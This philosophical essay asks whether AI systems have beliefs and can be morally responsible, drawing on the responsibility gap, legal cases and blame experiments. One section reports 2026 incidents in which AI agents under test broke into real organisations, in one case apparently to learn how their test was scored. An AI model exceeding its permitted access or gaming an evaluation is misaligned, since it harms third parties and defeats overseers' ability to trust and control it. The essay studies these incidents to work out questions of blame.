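Psychopaths are perhaps the closest human example of knowing moral rules without having moral feelings. They can be highly intelligent and can report what others consider wrong, but they show no genuine remorse and little sympathy for their victims. Véliz cites Neil Levy's argument that they are not full moral agents, because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and aren't responsible for being this way. She argues from this comparison that making machines more intelligent won't make them moral agents.

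Since psychopaths are sentient, the comparison can't show directly that sentience is necessary. Véliz thinks that moral agency may also require moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, which depend on sentience. She mentions evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and suggests that feeling less pain may make them less sensitive to the pain of others. But the evidence is a correlation, and something else might cause both traits.

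Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may be bad moral agents who understand that they are doing wrong and do it anyway. Or they may be exempt because they govern themselves poorly in many ways, not because they lack empathy. She also discusses Elisa Aaltola's argument that psychopaths can represent others' feelings but don't share them, whereas autistic people share others' feelings but find them harder to represent. Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires shared feeling. Jeanette Kennett holds that autistic people lack empathy but can still deliberate morally, so empathy isn't necessary. Because Aaltola and Kennett disagree about whether autistic people have empathy, which both arguments depend on, neither argument settles much about machines.

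The comparison is more useful if we imagine two versions of the hospital's agent, neither of which feels anything. One can explain why it is wrong to endanger patients, but this never affects its orders. The other reliably refuses dangerous orders, even when a doctor insists and refusing makes its task harder. The first resembles a psychopath as Levy describes him, while the second responds to the considerations that leave a psychopath unmoved. If psychopaths are exempt from responsibility because moral reasons don't move them, that argument does not exempt the second agent. If they are exempt because they feel no guilt, both agents are exempt too.

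### Can we blame something that can't suffer?

Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, thinks two considerations count strongly against the view that an agent without experiences can be morally responsible. One, which resembles Véliz's argument, is that a robot carer may follow the rules of good care but has no idea why they matter, whereas people know from experience how much neglect and rudeness can hurt.

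The other consideration is about blame, which Bernáth regards as a mild punishment, or as an attitude that involves some readiness to punish. He thinks its purpose is to make the wrongdoer feel guilt or shame. An unconscious being can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. It is therefore not a fitting target of blame, and so not morally responsible. Robert Sparrow had earlier raised this problem about autonomous weapons.

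Bernáth imagines that you blame a woman for something she did. She agrees that you have good reason to be angry, sees that she should have acted differently and promises to do better, but feels nothing. He thinks you would wonder whether there was any point in blaming her, since you could simply have told her what was wrong with her action.

This suggests that blame often aims at a feeling. But it doesn't show that the woman wasn't responsible, and if she had cheated you, her lack of remorse might make you angrier. Semler draws a similar distinction about praise. If we praise people partly to make them happy, praising an unconscious agent for that reason would be out of place, but the agent could still be praiseworthy.

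Bernáth's argument is strongest for accountability, the kind of responsibility that involves resentment and sanctions. Even if the hospital's agent feels nothing, the penicillin order could still be attributable to it, and a doctor could properly ask it for its reasons. Semler accepts that her conclusion won't persuade people who, like Strawson and Shoemaker, give emotions a central role in their theories of responsibility.

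Bernáth's main target is a different defence of machine responsibility, which he calls the Extension Argument. He reconstructs it from the work of Dennett and the legal theorist Jaap Hage:

1. No difference between people and advanced unconscious machines is relevant to moral responsibility.
2. If there is no such difference, we should decide whether to hold either of them responsible by considering the consequences.
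3. It could turn out that holding unconscious machines responsible has good consequences overall.
4. If holding a kind of being responsible has good consequences overall, that kind of being is responsible.

It follows that unconscious machines could be responsible. Hage supports the first premise by arguing that physical events have physical causes, which leaves no causal role for conscious experience. Bernáth replies that science gives us no more reason to believe that experiences exist than to believe that they cause anything. If we believe they exist because we have them, we can believe on the same grounds that pain makes us pull a hand away from a hammer. If Hage denied that experiences exist, it would be hard to explain why any consequence was good or bad.

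The other premises also have problems. Hage rejects the intuition that consciousness matters to responsibility, but the second and fourth premises rest on moral intuitions that are more controversial. The third assumes we could find out what would follow from holding machines responsible, though philosophers don't even agree on whether holding people responsible does more good than harm. The fourth seems the least plausible, because treating an innocent person as responsible for an accident might be useful but wouldn't make him responsible.

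None of this refutes Semler, who argues that other processes could perform the functions that consciousness performs in people. She doesn't claim that consciousness has no effects, and she doesn't appeal to the consequences of blame. Bernáth's point about blame is a more serious challenge to her than his criticisms of the Extension Argument.

Bernáth suggests that defenders of machine responsibility should instead follow Strawson. If people spontaneously began to blame machines, these defenders could argue that the practice made the machines responsible. He doubts this would be enough, because people may be unable to blame a machine in this way without regarding it as conscious. Freire and colleagues report that many users already attribute some consciousness to language models, and that this tendency increases with use. A practice of blaming machines could therefore arise from a mistaken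 belief that they are conscious.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) think future systems might achieve a limited form of moral agency without consciousness. If being a moral patient requires consciousness, such a system could wrong others but could not be wronged itself. They think current systems are far from this and lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, because these systems pursue objectives their designers chose. This standard seems too strict for the question about blame, since a bacterium didn't choose its objectives either.

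### "This agent ordered the drug" and "I ordered the drug"

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, see a different obstacle. They argue that a machine could in principle meet almost all of what the usual control and epistemic conditions require. It can detect that someone is drowning as we do, from shouts and waving arms, and respond by calling for help. It can also have states that represent the world and guide what it does. Those states must be available for reasoning and action, but Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think they needn't involve any experience. For example, a distracted driver who gets home safely uses information about other cars without attending to it.

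Machines can also represent the consequences of their actions and the alternatives to them. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think a system can represent that an action is wrong as long as it has a function that assigns a moral value to each combination of action and circumstances. Such a function may be enough for believing that an action is wrong, but it isn't enough for understanding why, because a lookup table could do the same. In reply to a similar objection, they say that GPT-3 could already hold intelligible conversations, so it might be able to hold a moral one. That reply faces the facsimile problem, because a fluent conversation could reproduce moral reasoning from the model's training data.

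Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think that machines might fail the condition of being aware of one's own actions. In one example, Marta takes a test that changes the colour of her nose if she has COVID-19. The light in her room misleads her into thinking that the colour hasn't changed, so she goes to the cinema. On the way, she hears a neighbour shout, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19". If she doesn't realise that she is the Marta in question, she believes that Marta is doing something wrong, but not that she herself is. They conclude that she isn't responsible, because she lacks a *de se*, or first-person, representation, which she would express by saying "I am going to the cinema with COVID-19".

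Something similar could happen in the hospital if several agents work there and each order is labeled with the agent that placed it. One agent processes a chart and finds that Agent 7 is ordering penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it. It believes the order is dangerous and wrong, and it messages Agent 7 to ask it to stop. But the agent is itself Agent 7, and it believes "this agent is ordering the drug" without believing "I am ordering the drug", so it waits for a reply instead of stopping. Giving it a name doesn't solve the problem, since it must also know that the name is its own.

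Adding more ordinary facts doesn't help either. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller adapt an argument of David Lewis's to two robots from *Star Wars*. C3PO is describing events aloud and R2D2 is beeping. Both know everything about their surroundings that someone could write in a book, including which robot is talking and which is beeping. Neither could work out from these facts alone which robot it is.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have the missing first-person information. Some explain first-person representation by conscious experience, and on their view we can't yet say whether a machine could represent itself this way. Sebastián has argued elsewhere that first-person representation depends on self-maintenance, as when an organism keeps track of its own condition to stay alive. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't maintain itself, but the hospital's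 agent barely does, since technicians keep it running. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation. If they are right, this reason for exempting machines from responsibility fails.

Farina (2022) replies to Sebastián in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*. She argues that a being can represent itself only if it already has a minimal self, which she describes as a sense of ownership. Her example is Eva, who throws a cricket ball at a shop window without being aware that she is the one throwing it. If someone asks why she did it, she will say she didn't. Farina thinks Eva isn't morally responsible, whatever she was considering beforehand. Since a sense of ownership seems to require the ability to sense, Farina concludes that the question leads back to phenomenal consciousness. She looks for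 a possible answer in artificial animals, such as a swimming stingray that scientists at Harvard built with living tissue in 2016.

If Farina is right, a system that only processes text is a very poor candidate for responsibility. But the example of Eva doesn't show that ownership must be felt. Her problem may be that information about who is throwing the ball doesn't reach the processes by which she controls and explains her actions. The agent that sends a message to itself has the same problem, and its developers might be able to fix the problem without giving the agent feelings.

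Engineers could test for this link by showing the agent a dangerous order and varying who placed it. If the agent cancelled its own orders directly but contacted the right colleague about everyone else's, it would be distinguishing its own actions from others'. They should then remove the names from the orders, so that the agent couldn't rely on matching them. The test would be hardest if the other orders came from a copy of the same model, which would write in the same style. If the agent could still identify its own orders by using the record of what it had done during the job, it would have at least a functional form of first-person representation.

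Writing "I ordered the drug" is much weaker evidence, because models learn from text in which people constantly describe their own actions. Models' answers can also fail to match their internal states, as in the forecasts that Sarfati and colleagues studied, but such a model might still recognise an action as its own. People can know what they are doing without knowing which brain processes led them to do it. The hospital's agent could therefore report its internal states poorly and still be aware that it was the one ordering the penicillin.

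## Who is responsible when an AI system acts on a false belief?

The patient's family will want to know who is to blame for her shock, whatever philosophers conclude about the hospital's agent. The agent may be exempt from blame because it isn't a moral agent. If it is one, it may still have an excuse, because it falsely believed that she had no allergy. The people who built, bought and supervised it may say they couldn't have known what it would do. If the agent is either exempt or excused, and these people are excused too, nobody is to blame.

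### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) begins *The responsibility gap* with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the result. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is to blame. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and it falls into a hole, we don't hold him responsible.

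Matthias then imagines a Mars vehicle that steers itself. It photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses these records to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that he gave no command. The programmer can say that the program worked correctly and that the mistake came from what the vehicle learned on Mars. Matthias thinks that more and more machines will be like this, and that it would be unjust to blame people for what they can't sufficiently control.

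He says little about blaming the machine itself. Robert Sparrow supplied this part of the argument in *Killer Robots* (2007), where he imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer for a decision that neither of them made. Blaming the weapon would make no sense, because nobody can punish it. Combined, the two arguments have five steps:

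1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them.
2. The people who make and use a learning machine can't predict or control everything it does.
3. So they aren't responsible for some of the harm it causes.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of this harm, even when it seems to call for blame.

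Beliefs matter to both the humans' responsibility and the agent's. The supplier and the hospital didn't believe that the agent would order penicillin for this patient. The agent may have no beliefs, or it may have them but lack something else that responsibility requires. If its only defence is an honest mistake about the allergy, the fourth step is too strong, because the mistake would excuse the agent this time, but the agent could be to blame on another occasion when it knew the facts.

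Matthias's reasons for the second step fit language models imperfectly. He stresses machines that keep learning while people use them, and he says nobody can look at the information stored in a neural network. The hospital's agent has fixed weights, so the supplier could test the same model that later placed the order, and researchers can now partly recover what a model represents. But nobody could have predicted this particular order, because every patient's file is new to the agent and chance plays a part in the choice of each token.

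### Risks, accidents and limited responsibility

One reply is that people can be to blame for using a machine they can't predict. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) summarises the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus's view that the user of an AI system is responsible for what it causes insofar as the user knowingly took a risk. Suppose the supplier's tests showed that the agent overlooks 3% of documented allergies, and the hospital treats 1,000 patients a year with a documented allergy. Nobody can predict which patients the agent will endanger, but anyone who has read the test report should expect about 30 cases a year.

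Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind, arguing that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, a given lift may still go wrong. But blame doesn't require certainty about a particular case. A man who fires a gun into a crowd is to blame even though he doesn't know whom he will hit. If Fischer and Tognazzini are right that a wrongdoer need only believe that someone might get hurt, the hospital's managers had the belief that blame requires. On a more demanding view, such as Zimmerman's, there may be more cases in which no one is responsible.

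Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling dangerous lifts without proper warnings, but adds that there may have been no safer kind to sell. The hospital did have a safer option, which was to keep the pharmacist's check. If the supplier never tested how often its agent overlooks allergies, it is probably to blame for not knowing, as a careless doctor would be.

This reply doesn't cover harm that occurs even though everyone was careful. Suppose the agent overlooked fewer allergies than doctors do, the hospital kept the pharmacist's check, and the pharmacist made an understandable mistake. Matthias describes a similar case, a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it err towards finding cancer, because missing a tumour is more dangerous than a false alarm. A healthy person who receives a false alarm may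 suffer badly, but the designers did the best they could. We can treat such harm as an accident and share the cost through taxes or insurance, as we do with other accidents.

Whether what happened was only an accident may depend on what the system believed. If the agent's search failed as a valve might, nobody did anything wrong. The same seems true if the agent made a reasonable mistake about the allergy, since we also call a careful doctor's honest mistake an accident. But "accident" would seem the wrong word if the agent believed that the patient was allergic and that the drug might kill her, and ordered it anyway. If the agent still couldn't be to blame, because it lacked consciousness or moral understanding, this would be the clearest example of a responsibility gap. The gap is therefore less troubling when the agent acted on a false belief than when it acted on a true one.

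In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any such gap, arguing that our ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to include machines. The distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability helps show how this might work. We could attribute the order to the agent's settled tendency to pass over old notes, demand its reasons, and retrain it or withdraw it from use. Holding the agent responsible in this limited sense would help protect other patients, but the original problem would remain if the family wants someone who deserves their blame and resentment.

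### Statements that nobody stands behind

When a doctor writes "no allergy found" in a chart, she vouches for it, and the nurse can complain to her if it is false. Frankish denies that chatbots assert anything. If the same is true of the hospital's agent, the agent's entry looked like a statement but nobody had made one, so nobody lied to the nurse or was careless in what they told her.

An organisation can be responsible for what an AI system says even if no person vouches for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's rules didn't allow. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal didn't need to decide what the chatbot believed.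 The customer had no reason to trust the chatbot less than any other part of the airline's website.

This settles who has to pay, but the airline's fault is unusual. If an employee had given the customer the same advice, we could ask whether she was lying, guessing or honestly mistaken. Here the airline was bound by a statement that perhaps no employee had ever believed or even considered. Its mistake came earlier, when it gave customers a source of information without making sure the information was accurate. Similarly, a hospital vouches for its charts when it expects nurses to act on them.

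The hospital could try to avoid this by marking every entry with a warning that a machine wrote it and that staff must check it. That would be fair to a nurse who had the time and the means to check. If she had 40 drugs to give in an hour and couldn't open records from other clinics, the warning would mainly make it easier to blame her. Madeleine Elish has called the human operator nearest to an automated system a "moral crumple zone", because the operator often gets too much of the blame when the system fails.

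### How courts find knowledge

Courts regularly decide what people knew or intended without being able to look into their minds. Gervais and Nay (2026) collect examples from American law in *The Phantom Agent*. Judges and juries usually infer intent from what someone did and the circumstances. If he deliberately avoided learning a fact, they may treat him as having known it. Under tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs, a person can intend a harm she didn't want if she knew it was substantially certain to happen. In the contract case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously.

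Courts can go further with companies by combining what several employees knew. Suppose one manager at the hospital knew that the agent often overlooked old notes, and another knew that nobody was checking its orders any more. Neither knew enough to foresee the accident, but a court might treat the hospital as knowing both facts. It could do so without deciding whether List is right that organisations really have beliefs.

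Computer programs raise a harder question, because there may be nobody thinking about a transaction when it takes place. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange. Its programmer had set the program to ask a very high price, 10 bitcoin for one ether, if the exchange had too few orders to calculate a normal price. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside prices. Quoine's software then closed the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, and bought ether for them from B2C2 at about 250 times the usual price.

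Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void under the law of mistake. A contract can be void if one party is fundamentally mistaken about its terms and the other party knows this. Both parties had traded through programs, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. It noted that the programs were deterministic, meaning that they always produced the same output from the same input and had no mind of their own. It therefore asked what the programmer had known or believed between writing the program and the trades. Most of the judges found that when he set the price, he didn't believe that only a mistake would lead anyone to accept it, so B2C2 won.

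Lord Mance disagreed. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have realised on learning of the trades, which was that something had gone badly wrong. Philosophers disagree in a similar way about whether blame requires actual awareness or whether it is enough that someone should have known.

The majority's approach would be hard to apply to the penicillin order. Nobody at the supplier wrote a rule telling the agent to order penicillin in these circumstances, and none of its engineers had heard of the patient. If only their beliefs counted, a court would conclude that nobody knew of the danger, even if the clinic's note was in the agent's input the whole time. Lord Mance's question is more useful here, because any pharmacist who saw the note next to the order would have known the order was a mistake.

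### Treating intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay think the law can deal with AI systems without deciding whether they have minds. They argue that courts use intent to decide whether a contract binds, how severely to punish someone and when to impose stricter duties, and that it was never simply a report of someone's inner state. They conclude that a court should ask whether it has good reason to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one of these purposes. If it does, it should attribute the conduct to the people or firms behind the system, much as an employer is responsible for what an employee does at work.

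Their proposal depends on separating the question of whether a system is a legal person, with rights of its own, from the question of whom the law should attribute its behaviour and the intent behind it to. They are content for the system not to be a legal person. Companies are legal persons, but American statutes on electronic contracts already recognise agreements made by "electronic agents" that have no legal status. The intent behind such an agreement comes from the decision to use the program.

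According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, Gervais and Nay list five factors that a court should consider:

- Autonomy and initiative: how far the system's behaviour went beyond what a person had told it to do.
- Goal persistence: whether it kept pursuing an objective when it met obstacles.
- Inducement of reliance: whether its makers designed it to win people's trust or emotional attachment.
- Opacity: whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did.
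- Deployment context: whether it worked in a high-risk setting or with vulnerable people.

Gervais and Nay also report experiments on two of these factors. In one, they asked an AI agent to build a working web server, then confronted it with a series of failures, including missing software and corrupted settings. In the other, AI agents negotiated with one another under broad instructions, with no template terms to follow. Gervais and Nay take the results as evidence that such agents can persist in a goal and devise strategies that nobody gave them, but they don't claim that the agents were conscious or morally responsible.

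The hospital's agent would score highly on most of these factors because it chose the drug itself, the staff relied on its entries, and it worked with sick people. But these factors are much better evidence of whether a system was pursuing a goal than of what it took to be true. An agent that persistently tries to treat pneumonia may know nothing about an allergy. The Model Penal Code, an influential American text, distinguishes acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently, and the agent could act purposefully without foreseeing the harm. To decide whether the agent knew about the allergy, a court would still need the kind of evidence that philosophers and engineers look for, such as whether the agent's orders change when someone adds or removes the note.

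Other legal scholars doubt that existing rules are enough. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law, which governs those who act on another's behalf, doesn't yet have adequate tools for AI agents, though she wants to adapt it rather than abandon it. *Acting with AI* (2026) asks who is acting when a user gives an instruction, a developer has determined what the system can do, and the system chooses the steps. A doctor who tells the hospital's agent to "sort out the antibiotics", for instance, hasn't specified whether to use penicillin.

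Gervais and Nay's approach can settle the legal question, but not the moral one. If a court treats the penicillin order as the hospital's own act, the family may receive compensation. But that doesn't mean anyone at the hospital deserves resentment, just as an employer isn't a bad person merely because his driver caused a crash.

### Whom do people blame?

Philosophers who defend the responsibility gap usually assume that nobody would seriously blame a machine. Stuart and Kneer tested this assumption with 513 people in the United States, each of whom read one of 12 versions of a story. Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that "can make its own decisions". Jarvis is described as either knowing or not knowing about the pollution.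 Then either heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody falls ill, or a dry season makes the pollution worse and many people fall ill.

Participants used scales from 1 to 7 to rate how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it. Jarvis's knowledge affected their judgements far more than whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company. On a standard measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, knowledge had an effect of 0.219 on blame, compared with 0.038 for the type of agent. Participants generally blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee or the company, but the type of agent made no significant difference overall to how wrong they thought the action was, or to how much knowledge and desire they ascribed to Jarvis.

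Stuart and Kneer then tested whether people were speaking loosely when they said the robot knew something, as someone might say that a car "wants" to change lanes. They showed participants four statements together: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. Participants did not prefer the more cautious wordings for the robot, as they should have if they had meant its knowledge only as a metaphor.

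Unexpectedly, when Jarvis knew about the pollution, people blamed the robot less if it had made others ill than if nobody had suffered. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes people look for a human who can answer for it. That would suggest ordinary people worry about responsibility gaps too, but the difference in blame only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

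*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) describes a similar experiment with 347 people, in which the outcome had no significant effect on how much people blamed the robot. This time Jarvis was always a robot, and was always aware of a 20 per cent probability that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater. The simplest version of the robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more sophisticated version had these concepts, could hold a conversation and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most sophisticated version also had something like human emotions.

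People were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting anyone's health at risk, and they blamed it much less. Their judgments of the other two didn't differ significantly, so adding quasi-emotions didn't increase the blame. These participants apparently didn't share Véliz's view that a being must have feelings to be a moral agent. They also thought that using the fertiliser was about equally wrong whichever robot did it, so many of them judged that the simplest robot had acted wrongly but deserved little blame.

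More recent work shows that such judgements vary with the kind of system. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) found that people attributed more moral agency to AI systems than the amount of mind they perceived in them would predict. The highest-rated system, a self-driving Tesla, scored about as high as a chimpanzee but lower than a company or an adult human. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people judged even basic AI assistants, which serve purely as instruments, to share responsibility with their human users.

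Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases in which generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, such as a loss of data or a scam in which criminals faked a kidnapping. They divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the system itself. About 36 per cent of the participants assigned some fault to the system. Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault in law, and asked them to divide the fault again. The system's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company in between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases in which someone had blamed the system, depending on how one calculates it.

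### Evidence or error?

Stuart and Kneer suspect that people who ascribe knowledge to robots are making a mistake. They suggest that people take the intentional stance towards a complicated machine because it makes the machine easier to predict, but then slide into ascribing real mental states to it, and then into blaming it. Interpretationists such as Dennett would deny that ascribing beliefs on these grounds is a mistake.

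The experiments can't show which of these views is right, because the stories described the robot's mental state in advance. Participants who had just read that Jarvis knew about the pollution agreed that it did, without having to work this out from its behaviour. Their answers are better evidence about the ordinary concept of knowledge than about machines. If people thought that only a conscious being could know something, they would probably have objected to the description or chosen the more cautious wording. Their acceptance of it supports Shevlin's suggestion that belief is a shallow concept, which doesn't depend on any particular mechanism.

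Ratings of blame and responsibility are even weaker evidence. "Responsible" can mean "causally responsible", and participants may not separate this from moral responsibility. According to Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, people in the study by Longin and colleagues strongly perceived the AI assistants as tools, even though they gave them a share of the responsibility. A mere tool does not seem to be a fitting target of resentment. Nguyen and colleagues asked about legal fault, so their participants may not have been expressing moral blame either.

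If moral responsibility depends on our practices, as some followers of Strawson think, widespread blame for machines would better support the claim that they are responsible. But people would have to keep blaming machines after reflection. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, people shifted the blame elsewhere as soon as they learned that the law wouldn't accept blaming the system. They were following an instruction, so this doesn't show that they changed their minds about what the system deserved.

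### AI agents that broke into real organisations

As Nguyen and colleagues mention, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

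This finding suggests that the agents had a belief, or something that played the role of one, that they were in a test that someone would score. That was true, but it doesn't follow that they took Hugging Face's systems to be part of the test. An agent interested in the scoring could have represented those systems as a legitimate target, as someone else's property, or as neither.

A human's responsibility would depend heavily on what she believed and whether she had reason to doubt it. Suppose a company hires a security tester to attack its own network, and she breaks into a neighbouring firm's computers. If her client told her that the computers were part of the exercise and she had no reason to doubt it, she has a good excuse. If she saw strangers' names on the files and carried on without asking, she is probably to blame for her ignorance. If she knew whose computers they were, she has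 no excuse, even if she only wanted to know how the client would grade her work.

METR's finding about the agents' aim therefore doesn't excuse them. To excuse them, investigators would need evidence that the agents mistook the real company for part of the exercise and would have stopped if they had realised it wasn't. Investigators could run the same agents in a closed simulation, add clear signs that a target belonged to an outsider, and observe whether the agents left it alone. If the agents attacked it anyway, a false belief about the target wouldn't explain the attack on the real company.

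A false belief is more plausible when the people running a test have set it up wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that, by Anthropic's account, Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. If a test's instructions imply that everything the agent can reach is simulated, when some of it is real, an agent that relies on them is in much the same position as the misinformed security tester. We would excuse her and hold responsible whoever misinformed her.

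The people in charge of such tests can have false beliefs too. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, so the people who ran the test presumably thought the agents couldn't reach another company. Whether this excuses them depends on how carefully they had checked. Once an incident like this is public, other developers can't use the same excuse, because they have reason to expect similar incidents, even if they can't predict which agent will cause the next one or whom it will harm.

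### Does blaming the system protect its makers?

Many researchers worry that if people blame an AI system, they will blame its makers less. Kneer and Stuart's experiment with the three robots offers some support for this. When Jarvis was more sophisticated, participants judged the farming company less reckless and its decision to put Jarvis in charge less wrong. They also tended to blame the company less, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people may transfer blame from a company to a machine that seems to have a mind. They recommend great caution in ascribing rich mental states to AI systems.

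The participants may instead have thought that the company made a better choice when it used a robot that understood pollution and human health. It is more reasonable to leave potato fields to such a robot than to one without that understanding, just as it is more reasonable to leave a ward to a qualified doctor than to a first-year student. We can't tell from the experiment whether the participants transferred blame from the company to the robot or judged each separately.

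Nguyen and colleagues' results point to a more definite danger, because small changes in how jurors divide the fault can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose the penicillin patient loses $100,000, and a juror first assigns 75 per cent of the fault to the hospital, 25 per cent to the agent and none to the patient. When the juror learns that the agent can't be at fault, she moves 20 points to the hospital and 5 to the patient, who could have mentioned her allergy. Under comparative negligence, the court deducts the patient's share, and the patient receives $95,000. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any share of the fault receives nothing.

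Some of the blame may also shift to a user who can't afford to pay. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest a limited exception for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Each would be liable for the full amount owed to the victim, who could recover it from whichever of them had the money.

None of this requires us to deny that AI systems have beliefs. Blaming one party more doesn't mean blaming another less, as it does when jurors have to divide 100 per cent of the fault. If a surgeon and an anaesthetist both turn up drunk to an operation, neither is less to blame because of the other. A gang leader who sends someone to commit a robbery can't defend himself by pointing out that the robber knew what he was doing. Even if the hospital's AI agent were a moral agent and partly to blame, its makers might be no less to blame. If it has beliefs but isn't a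 moral agent, it can't take any of the blame from them.

Evidence about what a system believed can strengthen the case against its makers. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts use the way an AI system operates as evidence of human fault. If engineers found that the hospital's agent had registered the allergy and ordered penicillin anyway, and that it had done the same in the supplier's tests, the supplier would have to explain why it sold a system that disregards warnings. If the agent had never registered the allergy, the supplier would instead have to answer for how well the agent searches records. These two failures would be harder to tell apart if we refused to talk about the agent's beliefs, or at least its belief-like states.

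Under a California law signed in October 2025, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The hospital and its supplier could still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the penicillin order, and a court would then have to look at the results of their own tests.
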